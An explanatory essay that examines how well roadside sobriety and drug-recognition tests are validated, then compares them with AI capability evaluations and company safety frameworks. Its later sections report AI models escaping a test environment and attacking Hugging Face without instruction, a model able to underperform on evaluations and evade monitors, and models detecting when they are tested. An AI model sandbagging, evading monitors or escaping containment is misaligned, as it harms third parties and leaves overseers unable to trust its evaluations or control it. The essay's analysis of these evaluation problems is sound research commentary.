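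In the walk-and-turn test, the driver walks heel to toe along a line, turns and walks back. The officer looks for eight clues, including starting too soon, stepping off the line, raising the arms for balance and taking the wrong number of steps. In the one-leg stand, the driver balances for 30 seconds while the officer watches for swaying, hopping, using the arms for balance or putting a foot down. Two clues on either test suggest a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more.

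The two balance tests are somewhat like driving, because people have to remember instructions while controlling their bodies, much as drivers have to stay in lane while watching the road. The eye test is unlike driving, but it is useful because it detects a physical sign of alcohol that experienced drinkers can't suppress, even when they can still walk a straight line.

If an officer suspects drugs, a drug recognition expert may carry out a longer examination. *State v. Michael Olenowski* (Sabatino, 2023), a New Jersey Supreme Court decision, describes its twelve steps. The examiner gives a breath test for alcohol, talks to the arresting officer, and checks the driver's pulse, blood pressure, temperature, eyes and muscle tone. The driver does four balance and coordination exercises, including the walk-and-turn and the one-leg stand. The examiner looks for injection marks, questions the driver,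 and compares the findings with a printed chart of seven categories of drugs. The examiner then gives an opinion on whether the driver is impaired and by what. The last step is a laboratory test of blood or urine.

Los Angeles police began developing this examination in the 1970s, and police in every American state now use it. The IACP, an association of police chiefs, says it can establish whether a suspect is impaired, whether the cause is drugs or a medical condition, and which kinds of drugs are likely involved.

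### Validation against blood alcohol

Marcelline Burns and Herbert Moskowitz tested several roadside exercises in a laboratory in 1977. The three that became standard correctly classified 83% of participants as above or below 0.10% blood alcohol. In a 1981 follow-up, the researchers standardised the instructions and scoring. NHTSA, which sponsored this work, reports that ten police officers tested 297 drinking volunteers with blood alcohol between zero and 0.18%, and classified 81% of them correctly. The officers' estimates were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points, which is 30% of the 0.10% limit.

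Field studies in the 1990s found higher accuracy. In Colorado, 93% of arrest decisions were correct, according to Justia's *Standardized Field Sobriety Tests by Law Enforcement in DUI & DWI Cases*. Stuster and Burns (1998), in *Validation of the Standardized Field Sobriety Test Battery*, then studied the tests at the lower limit of 0.08%. Seven officers from San Diego's alcohol-enforcement unit tested 297 drivers who showed some sign of drinking. The officers wrote down an estimate of each driver's blood alcohol before measuring it, almost always with a breath test.

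| | Officer estimated 0.08% or more | Officer estimated below 0.08% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured 0.08% or more | 210 | 4 | 214 |
| Measured below 0.08% | 24 | 59 | 83 |

The officers were right about 269 of the 297 drivers, or 91%. They correctly classified 98% of the drivers who were over the limit (sensitivity), but only 71% of those who were under it (specificity). A critique reproduced by Alabama DUI Blog (2007) disputes the conclusion about accuracy, and the make-up of the sample is a good reason for caution. Since 72% of the drivers were over the limit, an officer who said every driver was over it would have been right 72% of the time. Many cases were also easy, as the average arrested driver had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.15%.

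If only 10% of the drivers had been over the limit, and the officers had kept the same sensitivity and specificity, 27% of the drivers they judged to be over the limit would have been over it. That figure may be too low, because 65 of the 83 drivers below the limit were at 0.04% or above, and the officers might have misjudged completely sober drivers less often. The study had too few sober drivers to tell.

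Stuster and Burns also calculated an accuracy of 94% by counting ten of the false positives as correct. Nine of these drivers had measured between 0.07% and 0.08%, within the breath testers' margin of error, and the tenth was under 21, so any alcohol level was illegal. Stuster and Burns made no allowance for error in the other direction, although a driver who measured 0.08% might really have been below it.

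The officers could also consider a driver's speech and appearance, so the results don't show how well the three tests work alone. In seven of the 24 false positives, the officer estimated 0.08% or more despite counting fewer than four clues in the eye test. The same officers also gave the breath tests, and researchers only occasionally rode along. Burns trained the officers and had helped develop the tests, so the study was not very independent.

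The study's most important limitation is that it validated supposedly direct tests of impairment against a proxy, blood alcohol. This was deliberate, because the law defines the offence by blood alcohol. Stuster and Burns wrote that "measures of impairment are irrelevant" because the tests had to correlate with blood alcohol rather than with driving. The eye test has the least connection to driving, but it predicted blood alcohol best, with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.45 for the one-leg stand.

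This matters fairly little for alcohol, because crash risk rises clearly with blood alcohol. An officer who correctly predicts a high reading has probably found a dangerous driver, and can confirm the reading with a breath test. Officers can't make the same inference about cannabis, because the level of THC in a driver's blood is a poor measure of impairment.

### The cannabis trial

*Evaluation of Field Sobriety Tests for Identifying Drivers Under the Influence* (Marcotte, Umlauf and colleagues, 2023) tested the exercises on 184 of the people randomly assigned to smoke cannabis or a placebo in the San Diego driving trial. Eleven officers, all certified instructors of drug recognition experts, ran the tests without knowing who had smoked cannabis. They used the walk-and-turn, the one-leg stand, a finger-to-nose test, a check of whether the eyes converge on a near object, and a balance test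 with the eyes closed. The study left out the jerking-eyes test, mainly because cannabis is unlikely to affect it.

About 70 minutes after smoking, the officers judged 98 of the 121 people in the cannabis group to be impaired, along with 31 of the 63 in the placebo group. As a test for recent cannabis use, their judgement had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 51%. The share of people judged impaired who had really smoked cannabis depends on how common it is among the people tested:

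| Share who have smoked cannabis | Smokers judged impaired, per 1,000 people tested | Non-smokers judged impaired, per 1,000 people tested | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% (as in the trial) | 533 | 168 | 76% |
| 50% | 405 | 246 | 62% |
| 10% | 81 | 443 | 15% |

A failed test is weak evidence that someone has smoked, since it multiplies the odds by only 81.0 / 49.2, or about 1.6. A passed test is somewhat more informative. If 10% of drivers have smoked, passing lowers the probability to 4%, while failing raises it only to 15%. The tests would therefore work better for screening drivers than for establishing that someone has smoked, although they would still miss one in five of those who had.

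The best defence of the tests is that officers on the road also have other evidence. They may have seen the car weave or smelled cannabis, whereas the officers in the trial had only the exercises and a short conversation. But if the other evidence makes it 50% likely that a driver has smoked, failing the exercises raises the probability only to 62%.

Nobody knows why so many people in the placebo group did badly. They were regular cannabis users who had agreed to abstain for at least two days, so lingering effects are one possibility. But those who failed had about the same THC levels and simulator scores as those who passed. The exercises may simply be hard. Sober people in the trial did about as badly on the two standard balance tests as the San Diego drivers who had been drinking but were below the limit:

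| Two or more clues on | San Diego drivers below 0.08% alcohol | Placebo group in the cannabis trial |
|---|---|---|
| Walk-and-turn | 40 of 76 (53%) | 35 of 62 (56%) |
| One-leg stand | 31 of 75 (41%) | 23 of 62 (37%) |

Earlier studies also gave placebos, with very different results. *A placebo-controlled study to assess Standardized Field Sobriety Tests performance* (Bosker, Theunissen and colleagues, 2012) found an overall false-positive rate of 16%, though 58% failed the walk-and-turn. Other studies found rates between zero and 35%. Marcotte and colleagues point out that these studies didn't use trained officers, and that some let participants practise beforehand; drivers at the roadside usually haven't practised. Practice seems to help, since the placebo group in Marcotte and colleagues' trial failed less often as the day went on.

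### What the officers believed

Marcotte and colleagues also asked the officers which treatment they thought each person had received. The officers thought 99% of the people they judged impaired had smoked cannabis, although they knew many participants would get a placebo. They strongly believed that 23 people had received the placebo, and judged none of them impaired. The officers apparently treated being impaired and having smoked cannabis as almost the same thing.

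The setting may have encouraged this. The officers knew that the researchers had screened out people with other drugs in their system or serious medical conditions, so cannabis was an obvious explanation for poor performance. On the road, poor performance has more possible explanations, but an officer who smells cannabis in the car has even more reason to blame it.

Officers can record different signs when they don't know who has taken drugs. In the AAA Foundation's study of arrested drivers, trembling eyelids were significantly more common among cannabis users than in the drug-free group, according to a summary in *Current Therapeutic Cannabis Controversies and Clinical Trial Design Issues*. In the blinded trial, officers saw trembling eyelids in 79% of both the cannabis and placebo groups during the balance test with closed eyes. Knowing that a driver had been arrested on suspicion of drug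 use may have made officers more likely to notice or record the sign. In the blinded trial, the cannabis group was also slightly better than the placebo group at estimating when 30 seconds had passed, although officers treat poor estimates as a clue.

The trial also compared the officers' judgements with performance in a driving simulator. Officers judged 81% of the people who drove badly to be impaired, but also 64% of those who drove acceptably. Of all the people they judged impaired, about 43% had driven badly, compared with 38% of everyone tested. The officers' overall verdict was therefore only weakly related to driving performance, although some individual clues, such as swaying on one leg, were more strongly related. A simulator is only a substitute for real driving, and Marcotte and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure necessarily shows true impairment.

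Fitzgerald and colleagues eliminated the false positives in the placebo group by counting people as impaired only if they failed the exercises and also had at least 2 ng/mL of THC in their saliva. But the researchers had asked everyone to abstain for two days and had excluded people who still had more than 5 ng/mL, so the placebo group was unusually likely to test below the limit. The saliva test also can't distinguish impaired smokers from those who can still drive normally.

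### Studies of drug recognition experts

Most studies of the longer examination compare the examiner's opinion with a laboratory test. The agreement is usually high:

| Study | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, 1993 | 71 | Laboratory supported the examiner in 84.5% |
| Arizona, 1994 | Arrests over about five years | At least one predicted drug found in 83.5% |
| Canada, 2009 | 1,349 | Drug category matched in 92% |
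| Quebec, 2021 | 2,982 | At least one category matched in 89% |

These percentages are weak evidence about false positives because the studies included so few drug-free people. In Quebec, 98% of the drivers had at least one potentially impairing drug in their system, so an examiner who always said "drugs" would almost always have been right. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* points out that the Arizona study left out most of the drivers whom examiners had cleared. Similarly, *Field Evaluation of the Los Angeles Police Department Drug Detection Procedure* (Compton, 1986) covered 201 suspects whom 25 examiners had already judged to be impaired by drugs.

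Downey (2023), in *Driving Under the Influence*, uses figures from one study to show how much the base rate matters. The examiners had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 60%, and 86% of the suspects had taken drugs. Of 100 suspects, the examiners would correctly identify about 85 and wrongly accuse about 6, so 94% of their accusations would be right. But most of those suspects had already failed a field sobriety test before the examiner assessed them. Downey describes four arrests in which the only evidence beforehand was erratic driving, so a lower base rate would apply. If half of erratic drivers had taken drugs, 71% of the accusations would be right, and if 10% had, only 22% would be.

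Examiners are supposed to give an opinion before the laboratory tests the sample, but drivers often tell them what they have taken. In New Jersey records from 2017 and 2018, drivers had admitted using drugs in 87% of examinations. According to the dissent in *Olenowski*, a statistician called by the state testified that examiners were over 1,800% more likely than chance to predict the laboratory result when the driver had made an admission, but only 90% more likely when the driver had not. Much of examiners' apparent skill at detecting drugs may therefore come from these admissions.

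The same records contain 2,551 completed cases with a laboratory report, and 105 of those reports were negative. Examiners had judged 82 of the drivers with negative reports to be impaired by drugs. The state divided 82 by all the cases and got an error rate of 3%, while the Public Defender divided it by the negative cases and got 78%. The Public Defender used the right formula for a false-positive rate, but 78% may be too high, because laboratories can't detect every drug and some drugs leave the body before anyone takes a sample.

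Errors in the other direction are just as likely. About 90% of New Jersey's tests used urine, in which most drugs can be detected for around three days. If a driver took a drug on Friday and was tired on Sunday, a positive urine test would seem to confirm an examiner's mistaken opinion that the drug had impaired the driver. *An analysis of drug recognition expert evaluations* used blood tests for 4,931 examinations in Maryland. Blood tests are better than urine tests for this purpose, but they don't prove impairment either.

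Blinded laboratory studies in 1996 and 1998 found lower accuracy. Defenders of the examination object that the doses were low, that participants could practise the exercises, and that examiners couldn't ask about drug use as they normally would. The first two are fair criticisms. The third also suggests that the examination's accuracy depends heavily on the questioning and less on the physical tests. In a more recent study, *Identification of ∆9-tetrahydrocannabinol (THC) impairment using functional brain imaging*, an examiner carried out nearly the full set of roadside tests without asking about drugs, and judged over 21% of participants impaired after a placebo.

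### How courts have ruled

American courts have mostly accepted this evidence. *DEC Program*, a guide from the prosecutors' association NDAA, says that almost all courts in the United States and Canada readily admit testimony from drug recognition experts. The high courts of Washington and Nebraska have approved it, though Washington also requires a laboratory test. Courts have been more sceptical when the testimony is about impairment rather than drug use. In 2022 the Michigan Court of Appeals excluded an examiner's testimony because the studies had shown only that examiners could detect drugs in the body. In 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts found that scientists did not agree on whether field sobriety tests indicate marijuana intoxication.

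New Jersey examined the evidence most thoroughly, in a 42-day hearing with 16 witnesses. The state has no per se limit for drugs, so prosecutors must prove that a driver was under the influence. In November 2023 its Supreme Court ruled by five votes to two that examiners could testify only that their findings were "consistent with" the use of certain drugs, not that drugs caused the impairment. The police must also make a reasonable attempt to get a laboratory test, and the defence must have a fair chance to challenge the examiner.

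Sabatino, writing for the majority, accepted that the false-positive rate was unknown. The majority relied instead on the examination's standard procedure, the published studies and its long use across the country. It also thought a better test of the examination would be impractical, because police can't lawfully stop and examine large numbers of ordinary drivers, and researchers can't ethically give volunteers the doses that some drug users take.

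Justice Pierre-Louis replied in dissent that an untested method doesn't become reliable just because it is hard to test. She also doubted that the limits would help much, since a jury that hears an expert call a driver's condition "consistent with" drug use will probably conclude that drugs caused it.

The dissent has the better argument about false positives. Researchers can measure how often examiners accuse sober people without giving anyone a dangerous dose, or any drug at all. They could recruit sober volunteers and mix them with people who had taken a moderate dose, as Marcotte and colleagues did. Some parts of the examination, such as the search for injection marks, would be hard to reproduce, but most would not. The majority's limits still do some good, because they stop examiners from claiming an ability that no study has shown.

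### Newer tools

A test on a tablet or phone could measure reaction time or memory and score everyone the same way, so the officer's expectations would not affect the score. This would not by itself solve the problem of false positives. Marcotte and colleagues note that even in controlled settings, cognitive tests have a limited ability to identify impaired drivers. Sober people's scores also vary widely, and police rarely have a driver's own sober score for comparison.

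The brain-imaging study mentioned earlier tried to detect THC impairment with a scanner that shines near-infrared light into the head. Impairment has no accepted objective definition, so the researchers had to create their own. They counted a scan as impaired when two clinical raters judged the person impaired and an algorithm agreed, using measures such as heart rate and how intoxicated the person felt. A model trained on these labels might be very good at recognising when someone is high, yet unable to predict bad driving.

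Sensors in the car could record driving itself. Deuber, Bechny and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for the REVELIO test-track pilot study*, plan to collect vehicle and driver data while recreational cannabis users drive on a closed track. They write that no reliable system of this kind exists yet. Their pilot is open-label, so participants and researchers know who has taken cannabis. That may be acceptable for testing whether the method is feasible, but drivers who know they have taken a drug may drive more cautiously, and the system could learn to detect that caution.

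### What a sound validation would need

A convincing study of any of these tests would start with an independent measure of what the test is meant to detect. For impaired driving, that could be performance on a closed track or in a good simulator, with the researchers deciding beforehand how much worse than normal counts as impaired. They should not use the roadside test or a drug concentration to decide who was impaired, because the study would then again be checking one indirect measure against another.

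Studies should be blinded so that the officers don't know who has taken a drug or how anyone drove, and the people scoring the driving don't know the officers' opinions. Participants should receive a placebo where possible, although someone who feels very high will usually guess that they took the drug. For the longer examination, researchers could have one examiner question the driver while another does the physical tests without hearing the answers. Comparing the two examiners' conclusions would show how much the physical tests add.

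The sober group should resemble the drivers police stop. Marcotte and colleagues included only people aged 21 to 55 without significant medical conditions. Older, injured or exhausted drivers might fail even more often. One of the San Diego false positives was a psychiatric patient, and Stuster and Burns thought her condition helped to explain her poor performance. The group also has to be large. If none of 60 sober people failed a test, its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 5%. If only 1% of the drivers tested were impaired, that rate would produce about five false accusations for every correct one.

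Researchers should report sensitivity and specificity separately, then calculate the positive predictive value at the base rates police are likely to meet. Those base rates will be quite different for random checks, drivers stopped for weaving, and suspects who have already failed another test. A single accuracy figure from a sample in which nearly everyone is impaired can't be carried over to any of these settings.

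Accuracy also needs to be measured separately for each drug. Opioids tend to narrow the pupils, while the cannabis trial found no significant difference in pupil size, so a pupil test that detects opioids may miss cannabis. An overall average would mostly reflect whichever drugs were most common in the sample. The New Jersey court left open whether examiners can reliably identify inhalants, hallucinogens and drugs such as PCP, because these had hardly ever appeared in the records.

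## Do capability tests measure AI danger any better?

Capability tests can catch a dangerous model that took little compute to train, which a compute threshold can't do. They measure some dangers better than others. In cybersecurity, a model can carry out the harmful act during the test. In biology, testers mostly ask questions, and good answers have proved a poor guide to how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory. In two public disputes in 2026, people agreed on what a model had done but disagreed about what its developer's own rules required.

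### From a named danger to a required safeguard

AI companies write most capability triggers themselves, in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" here means compared with what novices could have done with the tools available in 2021.

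Before releasing a model that might reach a threshold, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model may have crossed the threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can ask for slower work such as expert testing or a laboratory study. The panel judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and recommends safeguards, and senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation. OpenAI says the decision about the threshold reflects "holistic judgment" as well as test scores.

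A High rating in biology or cybersecurity requires safeguards against theft and misuse. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate ones. The automated score is therefore used to screen models, while the panel's rating determines which requirements apply, normally safeguards rather than a ban.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is less definite about testing. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, models that could replace the few experts able to design new ones, AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out catastrophic sabotage, and automated research. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give much detail about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low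 and lets them choose the evidence.

Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now separates what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google DeepMind has had a similar framework since 2024, with thresholds it calls Critical Capability Levels.

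### What testers have checked their tests against

The easiest tests to run are sets of questions. Experts write problems about virology or laboratory methods, and the tester compares the model's answers with theirs. A high score is good evidence that the model knows what an expert knows. But as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, people often treat these scores as predictions of how useful a model would be to a novice. Unlike an expert, a novice may not be able to ask a precise question or notice a wrong answer.

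Simulated tasks give the model tools and a goal inside a closed computer system. For example, a tester may ask it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and a computer can check the result. This is close to the real danger because cyberattacks are also carried out on computers. But a benchmark usually has no security team trying to stop the attack, and a tester who supplies a known flaw has already done part of the attacker's work.

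In expert red-teaming, specialists choose their own ways of probing the model and can follow up on surprising results, which a fixed test can't do. Their findings are stronger evidence when the model demonstrates the capability than when the specialists only give an opinion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, then built working attacks from them. Accepting that result doesn't require validating an expert's opinion. An expert who reads a model's advice and concludes that it would help a weapon-maker is more like a drug recognition examiner, whose opinion may be right but needs checking against other evidence.

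Researchers can also measure directly how much a model helps people. In an uplift study, they randomly give some participants access to AI and compare their results with those of the other participants. This kind of study best fits OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which is defined by comparing people with and without the model. Before Hong and colleagues' trial, however, participants in most public studies only had to plan an experiment or find information. The few studies that involved laboratory work had ten or fewer participants or lasted only a short time.

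OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall", also called positive predictive value and sensitivity. Calculating either would require a set of models already known to be dangerous or harmless. Researchers studying drivers can test hundreds of drunk and sober people, but only a few frontier models exist at a time, and there is almost no independent evidence about which of them could have helped cause a catastrophe.

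### The novice laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran their trial for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work alone on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that is common in research. A random half of the participants could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' usual safety filters switched off. The others could use the internet but not AI. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

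The trial's main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that AI would roughly double the success rate. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, also expected a large effect.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
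| Core tasks: average forecast | 27% | 12% |
| Core tasks: result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells only: result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group did no better on the core tasks. It succeeded more often at growing cells, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant (80% against 63%).

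Hong and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models like those in their trial had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, experiment planning and laboratory problem-solving. They chose the models for the trial partly by their scores on such tests. Anyone who took those scores as a measure of practical help would have expected the AI group to do far better than it did.

Participants' records suggest some reasons for the gap. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the assembly task they often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, mistakes that novices had little chance of spotting. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because much laboratory work is easier to learn by watching. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to find it less helpful, while those without it increasingly believed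 it would have helped them.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. So few people finished the core tasks that the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The forecasters had expected AI to raise the rate from 12% to 27%, a factor of 2.25, which is within that range. The results more clearly contradict their forecast of how many people would succeed. Only 4 of the 77 AI users did, so the true rate under these conditions was probably no higher than about 13%, half of what they had forecast.

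Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, so a longer trial might have found a difference in final success too.

OpenAI's framework doesn't say how large an improvement counts as "meaningful" assistance, so it is uncertain whether a 1.4-fold improvement would meet its threshold. The trial's comparison is close to the one OpenAI describes, because the control group had ordinary internet tools and no AI, much as a novice would have had in 2021. Even a good measurement of the assistance a model gives would therefore leave room for argument about whether the model met the threshold.

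These results are not evidence that the models of mid-2025 were safe. A real attacker might have some training, work in a team or be much better at using AI. But participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a complete project, as an attacker would. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate. Models have also improved greatly since the trial, and repeating it today could produce different results.

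The trial shows that written tests can give a false alarm about novices, but such an alarm may still be worth acting on. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI was already preparing stronger safeguards, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Mistaken precautions cost the company money and block some legitimate questions from biologists, but failing to take necessary ones could lead to many deaths. That argument supports using written tests as a filter more than it supports a law that would ban a model because of its score.

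### Why a test can give the wrong answer

Every test result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse dangerous requests, with the best available tools and settings, because a determined attacker might find ways around the refusals. It treats the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, since people keep finding better ways to use existing models. Letting a model reason for longer can also raise its score, so the result depends partly on how much the tester is willing to spend.

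Poor elicitation may also have affected the laboratory trial. All participants received four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model, and some barely used the models. However, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

Drivers try hard at roadside tests because they want to pass. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a model looks safer when it fails the task, so any lack of effort makes the result more reassuring. A company eager to release a model therefore has little commercial reason to keep looking for a better way to make it succeed.

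A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its own assessment that models may detect evaluations more often than the company believes. This problem is most serious for tests of how a model tends to behave. It affects capability tests only if the model then performs worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging.

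Some recent models can underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do so when researchers deliberately pushed it to evade their monitors. This result concerns what Astra can do under instruction, and in OpenAI's other tests it respected safety restrictions more reliably than its predecessor. Still, the result makes a low score weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. To address this, OpenAI's framework calls for methods that overcome sandbagging, or else a cautious estimate of the highest score the model could have achieved.

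Benchmarks can also become too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but a perfect score can't show how far a model's abilities exceed what the test requires. OpenAI was also worried about contamination, where a model has seen test material during training and so looks more capable than it is. OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than the previous model.

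Even an accurate test can't show whether a model has crossed a vague threshold. OpenAI's High level for AI research, for instance, is an impact equal to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic has put a number on part of its equivalent threshold, which a model meets if automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. If models' effective compute had been growing ninefold a year, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth, or two years' progress in one. Someone still has to judge how much of the acceleration is due to AI rather than to more staff or chips.

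### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026 and rated it High for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its framework requires at that level against a model acting on harmful aims of its own. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the group was also alleging that OpenAI had broken state law.

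OpenAI denied it, saying the wording of its framework was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company said it had meant to require those safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

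The text of the framework favours the Midas Project, though not decisively. The list of safeguards for High cyber capability includes protection against misalignment during "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the adjacent description of the risk, part of which OpenAI was in effect reading as a condition on the safeguard. But the ambiguity predated the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already listed these safeguards as only "probably" required. They also apply to heavy use inside the company, so the case would depend partly on how OpenAI had used the model internally, which outsiders couldn't see.

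OpenAI's defence also depended on measuring long-range autonomy, which nobody knew how to do well. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive test and had relied on proxy tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. The rule was supposed to rely on a direct test of the danger, but it had ended up depending on another proxy. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

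### The dispute over the "Critical" level

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity capability, and the other was a more capable model that it had not released. Several critics thought the attack showed that at least one of the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it specified adequate safeguards.

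Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level if it can do either of two things. It can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems without human help. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

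Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, both thought the intrusion appeared to meet this standard. But in Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026), Johnston accepted that the wording left room for doubt, because the flaws involved might not have covered "all severity levels". When Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models were at the Critical level, it did not answer directly, but called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a thorough review.

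OpenAI gave a fuller answer on 7 August, writing that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. It did not say whether those models included the unreleased one. It also announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a different model that had played no part in the intrusion. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

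The critics had a reasonable case under the second part of the definition, since the models had apparently broken into another company without being asked to. The first part is harder to satisfy with a single incident, because one company's computers aren't "many" critical systems. Whether the target was well protected and whether the strategy was new are also matters of opinion. A blood test can settle whether a driver was over the limit, but people still disagreed about whether this threshold applied after the models had carried out a real attack, which is about as direct as evidence of a capability gets.

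### Finding out too late

Unlike a compute estimate, a capability test can't be done until there is a model to test. OpenAI staff were already using Astra when the company announced that it might be at the Critical level. If someone had stolen the model during training, the later rating would not have helped. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the Astra announcement, still described that update as a plan.

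The July attack happened while OpenAI was testing the models' ability to attack computers. Testing a dangerous enough model in a weak test environment may therefore cause the harm that testing is meant to prevent. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own models were responsible until 20 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

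Better tests tend to take longer. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. A newer OpenAI model came out before the trial ended. If a regulator required a trial like this before every release, developers would have to wait months for the results. If it let them release models in the meantime, the results would usually come too late to matter.

Developers can gain time by testing unfinished models, and OpenAI's framework allows for this when its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development. Capabilities may still jump between tests, which Anthropic also lists among the limitations of its risk assessment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

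A company can also act on a forecast. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A document dated the day before had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic called that assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both can be true because one statement concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Anthropic's policy explicitly allows for expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. Acting on a forecast gives more warning, but it gives up the main advantage of a capability test, which is direct evidence of what the model can do.

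### The case for capability triggers

Capability triggers are still worth having, mainly because they can catch changes that a compute threshold misses. If a developer makes a model better at hacking through reinforcement learning, better data or distillation, a good hacking test will detect the improvement regardless of how much compute was used. A test can also clear a large model that has no dangerous skills.

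Developers can also use a capability trigger to decide which safeguards to strengthen. After the tests of Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more cyberattack requests and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. In one set of attempts to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A compute figure alone would have given OpenAI no reason to concentrate on cybersecurity rather than biology.

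Some evidence suggests that the trigger changed what OpenAI did. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and paused work that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra's use of tools throughout the company, and estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. It is hard to know how much the threshold contributed to these changes, because OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing security failure and also gave that as a reason.

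The delay was also short, as OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after saying it couldn't rule out the Critical level. OpenAI had written the threshold, run the tests, chosen the safeguards and decided they were good enough. That decision may have been right, but a compute threshold leaves a company far less room to decide in its own favour. Developers may argue about whether to count synthetic data, for example, but a total of 3 × 10^26 operations is clearly above a threshold of 10^26.

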